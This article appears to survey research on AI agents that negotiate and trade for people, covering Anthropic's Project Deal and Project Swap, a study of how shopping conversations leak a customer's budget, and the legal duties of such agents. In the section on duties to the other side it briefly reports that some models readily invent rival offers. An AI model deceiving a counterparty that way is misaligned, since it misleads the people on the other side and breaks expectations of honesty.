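The estimates in the table compare prices for the same items across markets. This is better than comparing raw averages, which cover different goods. For example, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 between two Opus agents. Anthropic points out that even the better estimates overstate how much better Opus agents haggled if those agents were also better at finding promising partners. It makes little difference to the person they represent which skill led to the better price.

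### Whether people notice a weaker agent

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their results in the Opus market higher and 11 preferred those in the Haiku market, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off.

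The evidence for the price gap is stronger than the evidence that nobody could perceive it. With only 28 people, a real preference for Opus of the size observed would usually not be statistically significant. The rankings also reflect which goods people ended up with, so a person might reasonably prefer a market where he overpaid by a few dollars for something he loved. Two prices $3 apart can also both seem fair for a second-hand lamp.

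But the survey made the comparison easier than usual by showing participants the results of all four markets side by side. A real customer sees only the deal her own agent made, so she can't know that another model would have got $65 for her bicycle.

The participants were also unusual in that they were volunteers from an AI company, trading with colleagues and spending money the company had given them. Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive. These volunteers may be more forgiving of an agent's mistakes than the public, and a company negotiating with strangers would have more reason than a colleague to exploit a weak agent.

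### What instructions changed

Some participants wanted their agents to be tough, including one who asked for low opening offers and hard bargaining, while another wanted his co-workers to think of him as nice. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Those higher asking prices explain all but about $1 of the extra $6, and the remainder was not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid 56 cents more on average, which is well within chance. Aggressive instructions also had no significant effect on whether an item sold.

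The instructions had a large effect on how the agents talked but no clear effect on what they earned. For example, an employee named Rowan asked his agent to play an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it kept this up through listing after listing, wiping away tears as it haggled over the folding bicycle.

This seems to conflict with the international prompt competition, in which some prompts did much better than others. But the competitors wrote whole strategies, including how to prepare and when to walk away, whereas an agent asked to bargain hard has to work out how. The participants in *Project Deal* also chose their own instructions, so those who wanted aggressive agents may have differed from the rest in other ways. Anthropic calls the finding preliminary and notes that a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra found that prompting strategy had an effect.

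### Ranking books after five minutes

Project Swap, which Anthropic published in September 2026, directly measured how well agents understood the people they represented. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude about what they liked to read. Agents then pitched and traded the books on an open trading floor to get everyone a summer read they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared that ranking with the one produced by the person's agent.

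After a chat of about five minutes, the agent put 61 per cent of pairs of books in the same order of preference as the person did. With ten books, that is about 27 of 45 pairs, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic describes this as surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it is still a weak basis for a trade, because an agent choosing between a typical pair of books will pick the one its principal likes less about four times in ten.

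The score counts every pair equally, so it is hard to tell how serious the mistakes are. An agent does little harm by confusing a reader's fourth and fifth choices, but it could leave her with a book she doesn't want if it confuses her first and last. People's middle rankings are also somewhat arbitrary, so even an agent that understood its principal very well would score below 100 per cent.

The agents traded well once they were in the market. According to Anthropic, the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. Better haggling won't help an agent that is trying to buy the wrong book.

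The researchers re-ran every trading floor dozens of times and found that the model mattered more than the instructions. This agrees with *Project Deal*, and in this study the researchers varied the instructions themselves. But a stronger model can only make better use of what its principal told it. Finding out more takes a longer conversation or access to other records, such as what she has read before. Most people would probably not want to spend much more than five minutes on the interview for a free paperback, though they might for a house.

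### How much to tell the other side

An agent that knows a lot about its principal can also reveal a lot. Some disclosures help the principal. For example, if Ana's and Ben's agents tell each other whether the price or the delivery date matters more to their principals, they can find the trade worth 7 points to each party instead of settling for the even split.

Revealing Ana's limit, however, can leave her with a worse deal. Suppose her agent also reveals that she would accept any deal worth more than 4. If Ben's agent can make a final offer, it can give her slightly more than four sevenths of the price issue and nothing on the date. Ana then gets barely over 4 and Ben gets nearly 8.29. A sensible agent would therefore usually disclose what its principal cares about most, which both sides need to know to find good trades, but not the least she would accept.

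The line is not always easy to keep to. Rowan's agent advertised for a bicycle and said it could spend up to $100 on the right one. The seller's agent asked for only $75 and they agreed on $65, but a tougher seller could have opened at $100.

### What a shopping conversation gives away

An agent can reveal a customer's spending limit without mentioning it. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an agent buy wireless headphones from a seller's agent in conversations of up to four turns each. In one condition, the buyer's agent had a description of its customer that included no amount of money. In the other, it had no description, only a budget between $50 and $500 that it was told to keep strictly confidential. A separate agent then read each conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay. It had no price list but could see any prices mentioned in the conversation.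 The study ran 720 conversations and used Claude Haiku 4.5 for every agent.

The researchers had assigned each of the six descriptions a limit that no agent saw. The last column of the table shows the estimates made after another agent removed details such as the customer's occupation, hobbies and possessions from the conversation.

| Customer | Assigned limit | Average estimate | Without personal details |
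|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate student on a tight budget | $50 | $88 | $91 |
| Recent graduate in a first job | $100 | $104 | $112 |
| Young marketing professional | $150 | $163 | $173 |
| Consultant who often travels | $200 | $260 | $241 |
| Music enthusiast | $300 | $377 | $366 |
| Serious audiophile | $500 | $510 | $486 |

The estimate rose by an average of $1.00 for each extra dollar in the assigned limit, or by 93 cents without the personal details. When the budget was secret, the estimate rose by only 21 cents per dollar, so the agents mostly did not reveal the budget.

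Each agent shopped according to its customer's description, and so revealed what kind of customer it had. The student's agent questioned whether a better pair was worth another $40. The audiophile's agent asked about driver impedance and lossless sound, and did not object to headphones at $399.99. Alavi and Nozari call this role coherence, meaning that the agent behaves consistently with the person it was told to represent. The agent did not break any instructions by doing this, because its customer had asked it to shop as she would.

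Phrases in the original descriptions, such as "every dollar matters", might have accounted for most of the earlier result, so the researchers wrote six new descriptions that didn't mention money. One described a literature student who shares a flat and takes the bus. With these descriptions, the estimate rose by 85 cents for each extra dollar of the assigned limit. The estimates were $142 for the student and $130 for the barista studying nursing, whose assigned limit was twice the student's. The estimate for the retired recording engineer was still almost exactly right, at $520.

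### How far a seller could use this

The spending limits in this experiment are prices that the researchers thought suited certain kinds of people, not limits set by real customers. The estimates therefore show that a conversation reveals what kind of person an agent is shopping for, and that Claude and the researchers have similar ideas about what such a person spends. A real consultant might want to spend much less on headphones than they expect. In an extension with three different descriptions for the $300 customer, the average estimates were $290, $386 and $480, so the estimates depend substantially on which details the agent receives. Using one model for every role may also have made the limits easier to infer from the conversations.

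A seller could not safely charge the estimated amount either. The student's estimate was $38 above her assigned limit, so charging it would lose the sale. But knowing roughly who will pay more is enough to decide who gets a discount. When the researchers removed all prices from the conversations, the estimates became far too high, reaching $1,390 for the audiophile, but the six customers stayed in the right order. A seller could use its own prices to correct the scale of the estimates.

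This can also help the buyer, since a seller who recognises a student may offer her a lower price to avoid losing her. Customers who care a lot about the product stand to lose, because they would have paid a moderate price if the seller knew nothing about them. Competition limits that loss. A seller who knows that someone would pay $300 for headphones can't charge that much if a rival offers the same pair for $200.

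Alavi and Nozari argue that no instruction to the agent can close this channel, and suggest three changes to how people delegate:

- an **anonymising intermediary**, which would stand between the buyer's agent and the seller
- **profile rotation**, in which the description behind the agent's behaviour would keep changing
- **federated aggregation**, which would combine many customers' requests so that no single one stands out.

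Protecting a customer's privacy means giving up some personalized service. For example, an agent that hides its customer's love of music has trouble asking about sound quality.

The claim about instructions goes further than the evidence. Removing personal details from finished conversations doesn't show what would happen if an agent were told to ask every seller the same questions about every product, then choose privately. Where prices are fixed, an agent could collect the whole price list before saying anything about its customer. That would not work where the seller sets a price only after talking to the buyer, as in most haggling.

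### Cheaper deals and unequal agents

Shahidi and colleagues base their case for agents on transaction costs, the time and money people spend finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. If agents do this work for very little, people can make deals that weren't worth the trouble before. Suppose the bicycle seller and her buyer each value the time spent haggling at $12. At a price of $90, each would gain $10 from the sale but end up $2 worse off after counting that time, so they don't bother. With agents that charge $1 each, both come out $9 ahead.

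*Project Deal* is consistent with this, since half of its items sold for $12 or less and few people would haggle for long over so little. But it had no comparison market where employees traded for themselves, so it is unclear how many of the deals depended on the agents.

Agents may also give ordinary people the advantages of a frequent trader. Most people buy a house perhaps once in ten years and face professionals who handle sales every day. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent could draw on experience from millions of transactions. They also expect new problems, including congested markets and prices that are harder to compare, and they leave open the overall effect on welfare.

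The side with the better agent gets more of these gains. Whether the person with the weaker agent ends up worse off depends on what she would have done without it. Suppose the buyer's agent is better and gets the price down to $87. If the seller would otherwise not have sold at all, she still gains $6 after paying for her agent. If she had previously been selling such bicycles at $90 with little effort, she is worse off. She could pay for a better agent, but once both sides do this, the price returns to about $90 and both are paying more for their agents. The extra spending would then help only the companies that supply the agents, unless better agents also find deals that weaker ones miss.

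To buy a better agent, customers also need to know which agents are better. Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for benchmarks and recommendations, along with attempts to game them. *Project Deal* suggests that customer satisfaction would be a poor substitute for them. Giving different models the same goods and instructions, as Anthropic did, would be a more reliable check.

Market rules could make an agent's skill matter less. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that a large economy of agents is on course to emerge unplanned and could worsen inequality, and they consider auctions as a fairer way to allocate resources. In one standard kind of auction, bids are sealed and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. An agent then does best to bid exactly what the item is worth to its principal, and it doesn't need to haggle. The first of the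 two rival buyers from earlier would again get the bicycle for $95, however clever the other's agent is. The agent still has to know its principal's limit, though, and an auction doesn't help people who have less money to bid.

### What an agent owes each side

*Project Deal* notes that policies and laws for AI models that transact on people's behalf don't yet exist. The obvious starting point is the duties of human agents, such as estate agents and lawyers, who generally owe their clients loyalty, reasonable care, obedience to lawful instructions, confidentiality and an account of what happened. For the bicycle seller's agent, these duties would mean respecting her minimum, keeping it from the buyer, telling her what she would want to know and asking her when it is seriously unsure.

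Loyalty doesn't always mean getting the highest price. The employee who wanted his colleagues to think him nice told Claude that the market was a chance to help other people take up hobbies. An agent that bargained one of them up by another $3 would have served him badly, because he also cared how his colleagues felt about the deal. An agent could only learn this by asking him.

Conflicts of interest are more likely with software than with human agents. Claude represented both sides of every sale in Anthropic's market, and a company that supplies both agents may have access to both parties' limits. People would not normally let one estate agent act for both buyer and seller without agreeing to it first. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* reports a framework by Jared Curhan and Jonathan Gratch in which AI can negotiate for someone, coach them, support their team or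 mediate between the parties, with different authority and risks in each role. An agent negotiating for someone is expected to favour that person, but a mediator has a duty not to favour either party.

Duties to the other side are narrower. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to knowingly make false statements of material fact to third parties, but under the official comment, statements about what settlement a client would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. By that standard, the agent selling the folding bicycle could say that its client hoped for $95, but it couldn't falsely claim that the brakes were new. Inventing a rival offer, as some models readily do, would probably also break the rule. The agent in fact volunteered that the bicycle needed repairs and still got $65.

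It is harder to say whether an agent owes the other side a fair price. In a negotiation over price alone, a duty of fairness to the buyer would conflict with loyalty to the seller. The conflict is smaller when there are several issues, because trades like Ana and Ben's benefit both sides. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic, before sending its own agents into such negotiations, is consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other party. Lawyers have reasons for restraint that an agent may lack, since they expect to meet the same opponents again and can lose their licence.

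Even if agents kept all these duties, they could produce results that nobody chose. People with cheaper models might consistently pay 12 per cent more for what they bought, even though no agent had lied or disobeyed, and a buyer would have nobody to complain about. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) asks whether someone harmed in this way could reach anyone with the authority to put it right. He expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He would prefer something like existing markets, where different institutions hold different powers.
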